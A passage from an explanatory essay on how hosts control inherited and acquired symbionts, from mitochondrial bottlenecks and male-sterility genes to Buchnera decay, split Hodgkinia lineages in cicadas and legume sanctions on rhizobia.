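| 1,000 | 1.6 points | practically none |

The model is symmetrical here, so the same proportion of offspring have 30 per cent or less. By itself, the bottleneck leaves the average at 50 per cent, but it distributes the mutants unevenly, so some offspring carry enough to fall ill or die while others are nearly healthy. With 1,000 founders, every offspring would have close to its mother's proportion of mutants, leaving almost no variation for selection to act on. A small number of founders has a similar effect in the model by Leeks and colleagues, because it makes the symbionts in each host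 more closely related.

Measured bottlenecks are narrow compared with the number of genomes in an egg. A human egg contains about 1.2 million copies of mitochondrial DNA, and the early germ cells that produce eggs contain about 1,400. For the human bottleneck, *mtDNA Heteroplasmy* reports earlier estimates of 30 to 35 genomes and more recent ones of about nine. Wolff and colleagues estimated 80 to 88 in salmon, and *Age-related accumulation of de novo mitochondrial mutations in mammalian oocytes* gives 54 to 85 in mice, with very wide margins of error.

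These estimates are so much lower than the counts because they give the number of founders that would produce the observed variation in a single random draw. If mitochondrial genomes travel in clusters, or only some of them replicate, the true number is higher. In the worms of Sequeira and colleagues, fifteen daughters of the mother with 34 per cent had a standard deviation of 8.4 points, from which the formula gives a rough estimate of about 32 founders.

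Kremer, Golder and colleagues (2025), in *The bottleneck for maternal transmission of mtDNA is linked to purifying selection*, tested the effect of the bottleneck in mice with random mitochondrial mutations. The median number of mutations was 29 in mice with a genetic change that lowers the number of mitochondrial genomes, 37.5 in control mice, and 58 in mice with a change that raises the number of genomes. They conclude that a tighter bottleneck strengthens selection against harmful mutations.

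The counts alone do not establish this, because a small sample also loses rare mutations by chance, whether they are harmful or not. Selection should lower the ratio of mutations that alter proteins to those that do not. That ratio was 0.36 in the mice with fewer genomes and 0.40 in the controls, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### Removing faulty mitochondria

A cell could also select against defective genomes directly, but it would first have to distinguish them from working ones. This is difficult when mitochondria fuse and share proteins, because a defective genome benefits from the proteins its neighbours encode. In the germline of female flies, mitochondria split into smaller units before their DNA replicates, so each unit holds few genomes and works only as well as those genomes allow. The cell then copies the DNA of working mitochondria more than that of faulty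 ones. It is unclear how the cell detects the difference.

Cells can also digest faulty mitochondria, a process called mitophagy. The evidence that mitophagy controls selfish genomes is mixed. Klucnika and Ma report that raising levels of the proteins responsible, including Parkin, removed defective genomes from fly muscle. But the fly germline could eliminate a harmful genome without Parkin, and mice that lacked Parkin did not accumulate more mitochondrial mutations. *C. elegans* worms without their version of Parkin carried more of the *uaDf5* deletion.

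In their mouse experiment, Kremer and colleagues disabled two other genes. Losing the first, which helps target damaged mitochondria for digestion, did not change the number of mutations. Mice without the second, which supports the general recycling of cell contents, had a median of 74 mutations, about twice as many as the controls. General recycling may therefore matter more for limiting mutations in mice than a system that targets faulty mitochondria.

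Such restraints do not affect all mutations equally. *Local mitochondrial physiology defined by mtDNA quality guides purifying selection* found that yeast cells selected clearly against genomes lacking one respiratory gene but only weakly, if at all, against genomes lacking another. A defect that cells fail to detect can still spread if the genome carrying it has a copying advantage.

### How plants lose and regain their pollen

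Inheritance through mothers also creates a conflict. Mitochondria in a male leave no descendants, so a mitochondrial gene's effects on males don't influence whether it spreads, unless they also affect females. The same is true of the male-killing strains of *Wolbachia*. In plants that make both pollen and seeds, a mitochondrial mutation can spread by destroying pollen. If the plant uses the saved resources to make 5 per cent more seeds, it passes on 5 per cent more copies of the mutation. A nuclear gene with the same effect would spread only if the plant made more than twice as many seeds, because the gene would lose all the copies normally passed on through pollen.

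Some mitochondrial genes stop a plant from making pollen, a condition botanists call cytoplasmic male sterility. These genes are usually pieced together from other mitochondrial sequences, and their proteins often damage the tissue that nourishes developing pollen. As plants without pollen become common, pollen becomes scarce, and any plant that still makes it fathers many seeds. Selection then strongly favours nuclear genes, called restorers, that silence the mitochondrial gene. Many restorers encode proteins that are imported into the mitochondrion, where they block or cut the harmful gene's RNA.

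The yellow monkeyflower, *Mimulus guttatus*, seems to have completed this cycle at Iron Mountain in Oregon, where the plants make normal pollen. Lila Fishman and John Willis (2006) crossed these plants with *Mimulus nasutus*, a close relative that mostly fertilises itself. The first generation of hybrids was fertile. In the second, about a quarter of the plants with Iron Mountain mitochondria had sterile anthers, the parts that make pollen, while plants with *M. nasutus* mitochondria did not. The Iron Mountain mitochondria therefore carried a sterility gene that nuclear restorer genes normally silenced in the Iron Mountain plants. The sterile hybrids had not inherited a restorer.

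Researchers later traced the restorers to two neighbouring sites in the nuclear genome. Andrea Case and colleagues (2016), in *Selfish evolution of cytonuclear hybrid incompatibility in Mimulus*, compared this region at Iron Mountain with the same region in a nearby population that lacks the sterility gene. Only the Iron Mountain DNA showed signs that a variant had recently spread under strong selection, which would be expected if the sterility gene spread first and a restorer followed.

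Nobody observed the earlier stage, when many of the Iron Mountain plants would have made no pollen, but wild thyme and bladder campion are at that stage now. Their populations contain some plants that make both pollen and seeds and others that make only seeds.

The monkeyflowers now need a restorer to make pollen, much as the wasp *Asobara tabida* needs *Wolbachia* to make eggs. The monkeyflowers' ancestors made pollen without a restorer. The sterility gene is still present, and a new mitochondrial mutation that the restorers cannot silence could start the cycle again.

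### Whether male animals suffer too

In animals with separate sexes, a male that loses fertility cannot make eggs instead, so harming him usually does not help a mitochondrial mutation spread. But selection does not remove mutations that harm males either, and they can spread by chance or because they help females. Biologists call this the mother's curse.

The strongest human evidence comes from French Canadians with a mitochondrial mutation that causes Leber's hereditary optic neuropathy, a form of blindness that mostly affects men. *Mother's curse neutralizes natural selection against a human genetic disease over three centuries* (Milot et al., 2017) traced carriers through 290 years of genealogical records. Male carriers had low fitness, mainly because more of them died in infancy. If men had passed on the mutation instead of women, it would have declined by an estimated 35.5 per cent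 per generation. Because women pass it on, the predicted change was a slight, statistically insignificant increase. The blindness usually begins in adulthood, so it is uncertain how the mutation could have caused the infant deaths.

A single mutation is not enough to show that males generally carry a heavier burden, so Paolo Innocenti, Edward Morrow and Damian Dowling (2011) combined five mitochondrial genomes with the same nuclear genome in fruit flies. The mitochondrial differences changed the activity of nearly 10 per cent of nuclear genes in males but very few in females. Many of the affected genes were active in the testes and other male reproductive organs.

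Critics point out that such results may depend on the nuclear genome the researchers chose. In *Mother's curse is pervasive across a large mitonuclear Drosophila panel* (2021), Lisa Carnegie and colleagues therefore combined nine mitochondrial genomes with nine nuclear ones. Mitochondrial differences affected wing size more in males than in females in eight of the nine nuclear backgrounds. This answers part of the criticism, but wing size is only loosely related to fitness. A larger effect in males also does not show that the mutations accumulated because selection did not act on their effects in males. Males may be more sensitive to mitochondrial differences of any kind.

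Michael Wade and Yaniv Brandvain (2009) also raised a theoretical objection. In *Reversing mother's curse*, they showed that selection can act on mitochondrial effects in males when females mate with their brothers, or when a male's condition affects his sisters' reproduction. A brother and sister normally carry the same mitochondria, so in these cases a mutation that makes the brother infertile can reduce the number of copies his sister passes on. It is unclear how often this happens in nature.

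Nuclear genes may also mask the harm, as they do in the monkeyflower. Phillips and colleagues suggest that selfish mitochondrial genes could be more common in animals than they appear because restorers have already silenced them. Finding healthy males in a population is therefore weak evidence against the mother's curse. Crosses between populations are more informative because they can separate mitochondria from the nuclear genes that evolved to restrain them.

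## Bacteria that feed insects, and how they decay

Aphids inherit the bacterium *Buchnera* from their mothers, as most animals inherit mitochondria. According to Moran, in *The Coevolution of Bacterial Endosymbionts and Phloem-Feeding Insects*, it passes to the next generation inside the mother, at the egg or embryo stage. *Buchnera* lives in host cells called bacteriocytes. It makes some vitamins and supplies the essential amino acids, which animals cannot make and which are scarce in phloem sap, the sugary plant fluid that aphids drink.

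Bennett and Moran (2015), in *Heritable symbiosis*, date the partnership between aphids and the bacterium *Buchnera* to 150 million years ago, while Gil and Latorre (2019), in *Unity Makes Strength*, date it to about 200 million. Almost all of the 5,000 or so aphid species still carry *Buchnera*, but the bacterium has lost most of its genes. Its genome ranges from about 416,000 to 642,000 DNA letters, compared with 4.6 million in its relative *E. coli*. The strain in the cedar aphid has only 362 genes for proteins. Tamas, Klasson and colleagues (2002), in *50 million years of genomic stasis in endosymbiotic bacteria*, compared two *Buchnera* genomes and found that neither had gained a gene or changed its gene order in 50 to 70 million years, though both had continued to lose genes.

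### How insects confine and ration their bacteria

An aphid embryo sets aside the cells that will become bacteriocytes before any bacteria reach them. *Buchnera* has lost many of the genes that bacteria use to regulate growth and division, so the host probably has much control over the size of the *Buchnera* population, according to *Effect of Host Genotype on Symbiont Titer in the Aphid—Buchnera Symbiosis*. Aphid cells also carry out the last steps in making some of the amino acids.

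Bennett and Moran describe a transporter in the bacteriocytes that limits amino acid production. It brings in glutamine, a raw material for other amino acids. Arginine, one of those amino acids, blocks the transporter, so when arginine builds up, less glutamine enters and production slows.

Researchers have tested host control more directly in cereal weevils, beetles that develop inside grains. Their bacterium, *Sodalis pierantonius*, supplies amino acids for the hard outer cuticle. The weevil's bacteriocytes make coleoptericin-A, an antimicrobial peptide (a short protein of a kind that insects normally use against infections). Login and colleagues (2011), in *Antimicrobial peptides keep insect endosymbionts under control*, found that this peptide stops the bacteria from dividing, so they grow into giant filaments. According to *Endosymbiont Tolerance and Control within Insect Hosts*, the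 peptide probably enters through proteins in the bacterium's outer membrane and binds to GroEL, which helps other proteins fold. Mutations in the gene for GroEL also produce giant cells in *E. coli*.

When Login and colleagues silenced the peptide's gene in weevil larvae, the bacteria became smaller, escaped from the bacteriocytes and spread into other tissues. The bacteria therefore stay in the bacteriocytes only while the host keeps making the peptide.

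The weevil has other controls too. *What can a weevil teach a fly, and reciprocally?* (Zaidman-Rémy, Vigneron and colleagues, 2018) reports that the same bacteria provoke an immune response when injected into the insect's blood. In young adults, the bacteria multiply while the cuticle is forming. Once the cuticle is complete, the weevil breaks down the bacteria in its gut and recycles them. Females keep a stable population in their ovaries, which supplies the next generation.

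This partnership is young. *Efficient compartmentalization in insect bacteriomes protects symbiotic bacteria from host immune system* dates it to about 28,000 years ago, when *Sodalis* replaced an older symbiont, *Nardonella*. Sørensen and colleagues date the replacement to 20 million years ago, but the *Sodalis* genome is still about as large as that of *E. coli*, which fits the recent date better. Sørensen and colleagues also report that antibodies to coleoptericin-A react with *Nardonella* from a palm weevil. Weevils may therefore have used this peptide, or a similar one, on their previous symbiont, which would explain how they controlled the new one so soon.

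Dependence seems to take longer to develop. Weevils without *Sodalis* survive and breed in the laboratory, although they have thinner cuticles, develop slowly and cannot fly. Tsetse flies, which have lived with their own bacterium for 50 to 80 million years, are sterile without it. Aphids without *Buchnera* have few or no young even when their food supplies the missing nutrients. Three insects with different diets are too few to establish a trend, but the weevil shows that a host can control a symbiont closely before needing it to survive.

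### Muller's ratchet

Strains of *Buchnera* do not exchange DNA, so a lineage that acquires a harmful mutation can lose it only through a rare reverse mutation. In a small population, the bacteria with the fewest harmful mutations may all fail to leave descendants by chance, and every remaining bacterium then carries more harmful mutations than they did. This loss is effectively permanent without recombination, which could produce an undamaged genome from two damaged ones. Biologists call this process Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist Hermann Muller.

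John Haigh worked out in 1978 how the ratchet depends on population size. Suppose that each genome acquires an average of U harmful mutations per generation, and that each one lowers reproduction by a proportion s. In a population of N, the number of genomes without any of these mutations settles at about

N e^(−U/s).

If U is 0.1 and s is 0.02, this group makes up 0.7 per cent of the population. That is about 6,700 bacteria in a population of a million but only 7 in a population of a thousand, and chance can easily eliminate 7. If s is 0.01, the group has just 45 members in a population of a million, so mild mutations are harder to keep out than severe ones.

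An aphid contains many *Buchnera* cells, but only a few of them start the population in each offspring. In a 2021 experiment, researchers bred pea aphids that carried two closely related strains and tracked each strain's share from one generation to the next. The shares fluctuated about as much as they would if 10 to 20 bacteria started each new population.

The damage makes the proteins of *Buchnera* and similar symbionts less efficient than those of free-living relatives, and heat disrupts them more easily. The bacteria partly compensate by making large amounts of chaperones, proteins that help other proteins keep their shape, but producing them takes energy.

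It is less obvious how a symbiont could lose the ability to make an essential nutrient, because its host should then die. Bennett and Moran suggest that this happens when the host's food temporarily supplies the nutrient. Some aphids live in galls, swellings on plants that probably contain richer sap. Their *Buchnera* has lost several pathways for making nutrients, so these aphids may be unable to return to poorer food.

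Hosts can also take over functions that their symbionts have lost. In mealybugs and psyllids, two other groups of sap-feeding insects, the symbionts have lost most of the genes for building their outer layers, and the hosts have genes that do this instead. As in organelles, each function the host takes over lets more of the symbiont's genes decay, and the host then has to supply more. Bennett and Moran call this an evolutionary "rabbit hole". Zachar and Boza similarly argue that dependence can evolve even if it brings no advantage, because decay makes it unavoidable.

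This dependence has other drawbacks for the host. Aphids have lost much of the immune system that other insects use against bacteria like *Buchnera*. The loss may have made it easier for *Buchnera* to live in aphids, but it probably also leaves the aphids more vulnerable to harmful bacteria.

*Mutational Meltdown in Primary Endosymbionts* argues that selection stops the ratchet before these symbionts collapse, which the ratchet alone should have caused long ago. *Stochasticity, determinism, and contingency shape genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria* compared 297 genes in the symbionts of lice. Symbionts with smaller genomes had fewer changes that alter proteins, relative to silent changes, which suggests that selection protects their remaining genes more strongly. The evidence is not conclusive, because this ratio also tends to fall with time as selection removes slightly harmful changes.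 Large insect populations probably help too, since insects with badly damaged symbionts leave fewer offspring. But biologists can study only the partnerships that survived, and others may have collapsed.

Some researchers attribute the rapid evolution of these genomes mainly to a high mutation rate rather than to the ratchet. The two can reinforce each other, because decay can destroy the genes that repair DNA. *Lineage-Specific Patterns of Genome Deterioration in Obligate Symbionts of Sharpshooter Leafhoppers* (Bennett, McCutcheon and colleagues, 2015) compared three strains of the bacterium *Baumannia*. The strain that had lost additional repair genes was also evolving and losing genes faster than the other two.

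### A symbiont that splits into many

Cicadas feed on xylem sap, the watery fluid that plants draw up from their roots. It is even less nutritious than phloem sap, and many cicada species rely on two bacteria. *Sulcia* makes eight essential amino acids, and *Hodgkinia* makes the other two and some vitamins. In some cicadas, *Hodgkinia* is a single lineage with a genome of fewer than 150,000 letters. In others, it has split into several lineages that live in separate cells, each with only some of the original genes.

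A split can begin when one *Hodgkinia* cell loses a gene and its descendants grow to make up part of the population. The cicada still gets what it needs because the other cells have the gene. If those other cells then lose a different gene that the first lineage kept, the cicada needs both lineages. A cicada that fails to pass on both will have offspring whose bacteria lack an essential gene, so selection between hosts preserves both damaged lineages.

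*No Transcriptional Compensation for Extreme Gene Dosage Imbalance in Fragmented Bacterial Endosymbionts* (Spencer, Łukasik and colleagues, 2023) studied six cicada species. *Hodgkinia* had split independently in four of them.

| *Hodgkinia* lineages | Cicada | Share of the commonest lineage | Share of the rarest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Tettigades ulnaria* and a *Diceroprocta* species | 100% | – |
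| 2 | *Tettigades undata* | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | *Okanagana oregona* | 45% | 2% |
| 5 | *Tettigades limbata* | 75% | 2% |
| 12 or more | *Magicicada septendecim* | 9% | 1% or less |

In the most extreme cases, the lineages' genomes total more than 1.5 million letters, over ten times the length of the unsplit genome, but they encode no new functions.

Splitting also makes some genes scarce. In *Okanagana oregona*, a gene kept only by the rarest lineage is present in about 2 per cent of the *Hodgkinia* cells. To test whether the bacteria compensate by making more RNA from such genes, Spencer and colleagues sequenced DNA and RNA from 18 cicadas. In all four species with split *Hodgkinia*, scarcer genes produced less RNA overall. Individual cells did not make more RNA from scarce genes than from common ones, and in *Tettigades undata* they made less.

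The bacteria also did not generally increase their output of RNA from all genes. *Tettigades undata* was a possible exception, but in one *Magicicada* the bacteria contributed 21 per cent of the DNA sequences and only 10 per cent of the RNA. The insects might still compensate later, when cells make proteins from the RNA. The cicadas were also adults near the end of their lives, when they may need less from their bacteria. No lineage has all the genes, so some gene products must move between cells, but nobody knows how.

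The host also has to pass on every lineage. If a lineage makes up a fraction p of the bacteria and the mother puts n randomly chosen bacteria in an egg, the chance that the egg receives none of that lineage is (1 − p)ⁿ. A lineage that makes up 0.25 per cent of the bacteria would be missing from about 8 per cent of eggs if each egg received 1,000 bacteria, but from only about 4 eggs in a million if each received 5,000.

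*Changes in Endosymbiont Complexity Drive Host-Level Compensatory Adaptations in Cicadas* (Campbell, Łukasik and colleagues, 2018) reports counts of the bacteria in cicada eggs. *Tettigades ulnaria*, which has one *Hodgkinia* lineage, put about 4,900 *Hodgkinia* cells in each egg. *Tettigades chilensis*, which has six lineages, put in about 12,000, and *Magicicada septendecim* about 30,000. The number of *Sulcia* cells varied only about twofold across the species studied and was lowest in *Magicicada*.

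Every *Tettigades* egg that Campbell and colleagues tested contained all the known lineages. In *Magicicada*, they tracked only two versions of one gene, so their results do not show that every lineage reaches every egg. They propose that the extra bacteria are a major disadvantage of splitting, although they did not measure how these bacteria affect the cicadas' reproduction.

*Sulcia* is passed down in the same eggs as *Hodgkinia* but has remained a single lineage in these cicadas. It has lived in insects for at least 250 million years, and its gene order is mostly intact. Strict inheritance through mothers therefore does not determine how fast a symbiont decays. *Hodgkinia*'s DNA changes about 50 to 100 times as fast as *Sulcia*'s, which may partly explain why it splits.

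### When hosts change partners

Some cicadas have no *Hodgkinia*. *Segregation of endosymbionts in complex symbiotic system of cicadas providing novel insights* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that four of the six species examined have a yeast-like fungus instead. The mother passes the fungus into her eggs together with *Sulcia*. A fungus from another cicada has the genes to make almost all the essential amino acids. The fungal symbionts are intermingled on the family tree with fungi that parasitise cicadas, so the symbionts probably descend from parasites.

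A replacement symbiont can also decay. *Baumannia* replaced an older bacterium in the leafhoppers known as sharpshooters between 80 and 175 million years ago. Its genome in the green sharpshooter has shrunk to 633,000 letters and has lost every gene for making the essential amino acid methionine. The insect's *Sulcia* cannot make methionine either. Bennett and colleagues suggest that the insect now gets methionine from its food or makes it with genes acquired from other microbes.

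A host can also add a second symbiont without losing the first. In the cedar aphid, *Buchnera* can carry out only the first step of making the amino acid tryptophan, which produces anthranilate. A second bacterium, *Serratia symbiotica*, has lost the genes for that step but has the genes for the rest. *Serratia* turns *Buchnera*'s anthranilate into tryptophan for all three organisms, so the aphid now needs both bacteria.

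These replacements show that *Hodgkinia* depended on cicadas more than they depended on it, since another microbe could supply the nutrients they needed. When the fungus took over, the cicada lineage continued and its *Hodgkinia* died out. Some aphid groups have even replaced *Buchnera*, although aphids that lose it in experiments are nearly sterile. The groups that replaced it may have survived because the new microbe arrived before *Buchnera* disappeared, which gave them time to adapt.

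However, replacement may be a less reliable escape than it looks. An insect lineage that lost its symbiont without finding another would have died out and left little trace, so nobody can say how often replacement came too late.

### Whether decay is a form of defection

A symbiont harms its host when it stops making an amino acid the host needs. The loss counts as defection only if it also helps the symbiont make more copies of itself. If the loss spreads by chance, the symbiont's ability to feed its host has decayed.

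Decay seems to be the better description for the green peach aphid's *Buchnera*. *‘Drifting’ Buchnera genomes track the microevolutionary trajectories of their aphid hosts* found several *Buchnera* strains within single aphid clones. Mutations that alter proteins were about as numerous as silent ones and reached similar frequencies, which suggests that most spread by chance.

But selection does favour some mutations. One recurring deletion of a single DNA letter disrupts a *Buchnera* gene for coping with heat, and aphids whose *Buchnera* carry it tolerate heat poorly. *Dynamics of a recurrent Buchnera mutation that affects thermal tolerance* reports that in cool laboratory cultures the deletion took over at a much higher rate than such deletions are thought to arise. A mutation with no effect on fitness should take over at the same rate as it arises, so selection probably favoured this one.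 The rate alone does not show whether the bacteria gained at the aphids' expense or the aphids also did better in the cool.

The 2021 experiment with pairs of strains directly measured selection inside pea aphids. One strain's advantage over the other could be as much as 50 per cent per aphid generation. With only 10 to 20 founders, chance would usually outweigh an advantage of less than about 5 to 10 per cent, so weakly harmful mutations can drift while strongly favoured ones spread. One new variant spread at both temperatures tested, which shows that competition continues inside hosts even when bacteria are inherited only through the mother. The variant had no detectable effect on the aphids, so it is not a clear case of defection.

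*Hodgkinia* is harder to classify. A lineage that has lost a gene lives off its neighbours' products, as mitochondrial genomes with deletions do in *C. elegans*. Those genomes also increase their share of the mitochondrial DNA inside their hosts. Neither Spencer and colleagues nor Campbell and colleagues measured whether damaged *Hodgkinia* lineages have a similar advantage, and these lineages could have spread by chance.

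A host cannot prevent decay in the same way as defection. Strict vertical transmission and a small number of founders keep defectors away from helpful strains, but they speed up Muller's ratchet by shrinking the symbiont population and preventing recombination between strains. Mixing symbionts from different hosts could slow the ratchet, but it would give defectors new hosts to invade. A host that rewards its best symbionts can hold back a defector while better symbionts remain, but it cannot select for a gene that all of them have lost. A large host population helps with both problems because selection between hosts can then remove both damaged and selfish symbionts.

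## Legumes that reward and punish root bacteria

Peas, soybeans, clover and other legumes get much of their nitrogen from rhizobia, soil bacteria that live in root swellings called nodules. Legumes do not pass rhizobia on through their seeds, so each plant picks up its own from the soil, where the bacteria can also live without a plant. *Buchnera*, by contrast, is inherited by aphids and depends on them to survive. A legume usually hosts several strains of rhizobia at once, and the models of transmission suggest that such mixed strains should evolve to take the plant's carbon and give little back. Yet most rhizobia fix nitrogen for their hosts, turning nitrogen gas from the air into ammonia that the plant can use.

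### How a nodule forms

Roots release compounds called flavonoids, which attract rhizobia. Compatible bacteria respond with signal molecules called Nod factors. When receptors on the root detect the right ones, a root hair curls around a few bacteria and traps them. The bacteria multiply along a tube called the infection thread and into the developing nodule, where plant cells take them in and wrap them in membrane. There they turn into bacteroids, the nitrogen-fixing form. *Host-imposed control mechanisms in legume–rhizobia symbiosis* (Porter, Dupin and colleagues, 2024) reports that one plant cell can hold 1,000 to 10,000 of these membrane packets, each with up to 50 bacteroids.

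Both sides give up resources in the exchange. The plant supplies carbon compounds, and the bacteria use at least 16 molecules of ATP to fix each molecule of nitrogen. A bacterium that fixed less nitrogen could store the carbon it saved or use it to divide. Nitrogenase, the enzyme that fixes nitrogen, works only where oxygen is scarce. A layer of tightly packed cells keeps most oxygen out of the nodule, and the pink protein leghaemoglobin carries in the little that the bacteria need to respire. The plant can make the cell layer more or less permeable to oxygen.

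A plant could avoid such bacteria by not forming nodules with them, which biologists call partner choice. Many soybeans have a gene variant, *Rj4*, that blocks certain strains that turn leaves yellow, and soybeans without it grow worse when those strains are present. But the plant responds to molecular signals, and the bacteria start fixing nitrogen only after the nodule has formed. A mutant that has lost its nitrogenase but kept its signals enters about as easily as its parent strain. Westhoek, Field and colleagues (2017) found in *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* that peas could not exclude non-fixing bacteria at this stage. A strain's signals are also unlikely to predict its performance for long. Porter and colleagues point out that bacteria often gain, lose and recombine the genes that affect how much they help, which would soon separate those genes from the genes for signals.

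### Soybeans in an atmosphere without nitrogen

In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues tested whether soybeans respond when the bacteria in an established nodule fix little nitrogen. They replaced the air around some nodules with argon and oxygen containing only a trace of nitrogen, which they estimated would cut fixation to about 1 per cent of normal. All the nodules contained the same normally helpful strain, so genetic differences between bacteria could not affect the result.

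The researchers prevented nitrogen fixation in whole plants, half of a divided root system, or single nodules. At all three scales, the treated nodules ended up with fewer bacteria, and the treatment roughly halved the bacteria's reproductive success overall. Treated roots also released about half as many bacteria into the surrounding sand or water. Bacteria from the treated nodules survived less well during five months in sand.

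The whole-plant test alone is weak evidence, because a plant without nitrogen grows poorly and has less to give any nodule. In the other two tests, the same plant fed both fixing and non-fixing nodules, so it must have supported them differently. Within 48 hours, the non-fixing nodules had become less permeable to oxygen and contained less of it, but they did not yet seem to be limited by their carbon supply. Kiers and colleagues concluded that the plant probably restricts oxygen. They also calculated that even 1 per cent of normal fixation would have let the bacteria quadruple in ten days, so the bacteria were probably not just short of nitrogen themselves.

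Biologists call this kind of response a sanction, though the term, like "defection", doesn't imply intention. Sanctions can do part of what inheritance does for *Buchnera*, because they make a rhizobium's success depend on how much it helps the plant. Usually only one or a few bacteria start each nodule, so when a bacterium helps the plant, most of the support the plant gives in return goes to that bacterium's close relatives. In the terms of the model by Leeks and colleagues, each nodule is like a separate host with a single founder, and horizontally transmitted symbionts can evolve to help. Rhizobia in nodules can therefore be subordinate without vertical transmission, because the plant limits their numbers and selection favours strains that feed the plant.

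The argon experiment measured the penalty for not fixing nitrogen, but it left out most of the energy that a bacterium can save by not fixing it. Nitrogenase deprived of nitrogen still uses energy to make hydrogen gas, whereas a mutant with no working nitrogenase saves that energy. Sanctions favour fixation only if the penalty is larger than the saving. *Experimental and modelling approach to the legume-Rhizobium interaction* tested such a mutant by giving it to soybeans together with its normal parent, and found no evidence of sanctions in the number of living bacteria in the nodules.

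### Strains that fix some nitrogen

Strains that fix a mediocre amount of nitrogen seem to be more common in fields than strains that fix none. Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, point out that sanctions must respond to small differences if a slightly less helpful strain can gain by diverting resources to its own reproduction. Kiers (2006) reports an experiment that held soybean rhizobia at about 1, 17, 33, 50 or 100 per cent of their potential nitrogen fixation. Rhizobia that fixed more nitrogen reproduced better.

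Peas can also detect fairly small differences in how much nitrogen their nodules fix. Underwood and Poole (2026), in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, used a highly effective strain and two mutants of it that fixed 67 and 43 per cent as much nitrogen. The 67 per cent strain formed smaller nodules when it shared a plant with the best strain than when it was the only strain. It formed nodules of normal size alongside the 43 per cent strain, so peas compare nodules with one another rather than with a fixed standard. The response was the same when the researchers divided a plant's roots between two pots with a different strain in each, so the comparison must cover the whole root system.

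Such a comparison gives less protection against a strain that is already common. When the 43 per cent strain occupied more of a plant's nodules, those nodules grew larger, though never quite to the size of the best strain's. Underwood and Poole suggest that a plant with mostly poor nodules cannot get enough nitrogen from the few good ones. If so, sanctions can keep a poor strain from spreading while it is rare, but may not reverse its spread once it fills most nodules. Poor strains could then continue to dominate a soil even though every plant in it can sanction them.

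### Bacteria that can no longer reproduce

When a soybean nodule dies, its bacteroids can start dividing again, but bacteroids in peas, alfalfa and alfalfa's relative *Medicago truncatula* permanently lose the ability to reproduce. These plants make hundreds of different NCR peptides, which resemble the antimicrobial peptides of immune systems, and deliver them to the bacteria. The peptides cause the bacteria to swell and copy their DNA repeatedly without dividing. The weevil peptide that confines *Sodalis* has a similar effect on cell division.

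Several experiments show that the peptides cause the change. *Impact of Plant Peptides on Symbiotic Nodule Development and Functioning* reports that free-living rhizobia developed the same symptoms when researchers treated them with NCR peptides. In a *Medicago* mutant that could not deliver the peptides, the bacteria did not change. *Symbiotic Outcome Modified by the Diversification from 7 to over 700* reports that, across ten related legumes, the species with more of these peptides had longer bacteroids.

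It is less clear that plants evolved these peptides to control the bacteria. *Varietas Delectat* reports that this enforced sterility arose at least five times in legumes and that the swollen bacteroids fix nitrogen more efficiently than ordinary ones, which may be enough to explain why the peptides evolved. Still, a sterile bacteroid gains nothing by keeping carbon for its own reproduction, so sterility removes that form of defection. But a bacterium can gain by resisting sterilization, which is a new form of defection, and some rhizobia have enzymes that cut up the peptides.

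The bacteria that benefit never become bacteroids. They stay in the infection threads and near the growing tip of the nodule, keep dividing, and can return to the soil when the nodule breaks down. In a nodule with one founder, they are genetically almost identical to the sterile bacteroids, so the bacteroids' work promotes copies of their own genes, as a liver cell's work does in an animal. Sanctions can still favour nitrogen fixation if they affect the whole nodule. Ryoko Oono and colleagues showed in 2011 that when sterile bacteroids fail to fix nitrogen, the plant's response also reduces the success of their fertile relatives.

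The effect on those relatives can be slow. In *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026) counted the bacteroids and fertile bacteria in pea nodules after 28 days. A strain that fixed about 30 per cent as much nitrogen as the best one had far fewer bacteroids when the best strain was on the same plant. Its fertile bacteria were smaller, a sign of starvation, but no less numerous. Nodules of a strain that fixed nothing contained more fertile bacteria than nodules of the best strain. In earlier work that the paper cites, the number of living bacteria in sanctioned nodules had collapsed by day 56. A small nodule is therefore an uncertain sign that its bacteria will leave few descendants, which limits what Underwood and Poole could conclude from nodule size.

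### Nodules with two strains

Some legumes sanction a poor strain even when it shares a nodule with a good one. In *Spatio-temporal control of mutualism in legumes helps spread symbiotic nitrogen fixation*, Daubech, Remigi and colleagues (2017) gave *Mimosa pudica* equal numbers of a nitrogen-fixing strain and an otherwise identical non-fixing one. The fixing strain gradually displaced the other, even inside shared nodules. In *Host control by Acmispon strigosus constrains fitness gains of ineffective Bradyrhizobium symbionts*, Wendlandt, Avelar-Barragan and colleagues (2024) tested nine pairs of strains on four lines of a wild Californian legume. In shared nodules, the ineffective strain always did worse than its partner, though the margin varied among ineffective strains.

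Shared nodules gave a different result in the pea experiment by Underwood and colleagues. Cells containing the fixing strain and those containing the non-fixing strain deteriorated together, and the two strains had similar numbers of bacteroids. The non-fixing strain had more bacteria that could still reproduce. The plant reduced its support for shared nodules as a whole, and the researchers conclude that sharing is not an effective way to evade sanctions. But whole-nodule sanctions harm both strains, so the non-fixing strain keeps its advantage over the fixing strain beside it. The result for peas is not settled, because *Managing Friends and Foes* reports sanctions inside shared pea nodules, although these sanctions weakened when aphids attacked the plants.

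One possible reason for the difference is that some bacteroids in *Mimosa* can still reproduce. A *Mimosa* plant that withdraws support from individual bacteroids directly reduces the number of fertile bacteria, whereas a pea plant would starve only sterile ones. Fertility cannot be the whole explanation, because a study of soybean, whose bacteroids are also fertile, found no metabolic difference between the parts of a nodule occupied by fixing and non-fixing strains.

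How much protection a poor strain gets depends on how often it shares. Suppose that a non-fixing strain leaves half as many descendants as a typical fixing strain when it has a nodule to itself, and g times as many when it shares one. If it shares a fraction m of its nodules, it breaks even when (1 − m)/2 + gm = 1, which gives

m = 1/(2g − 1).

If g is 1.5, the strain must share half its nodules to break even. If it shares only a fifth, g must be 3 for it to break even. Estimates of how often strains share nodules vary widely. Underwood and colleagues cite frequencies above 20 per cent, and *Mixed Nodule Infection in Sinorhizobium meliloti–Medicago sativa Symbiosis* found two strains in 27 to 100 per cent of alfalfa nodules, depending on the experiment. In some of those nodules, the less helpful strain did well.

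### Whether real cheats exist

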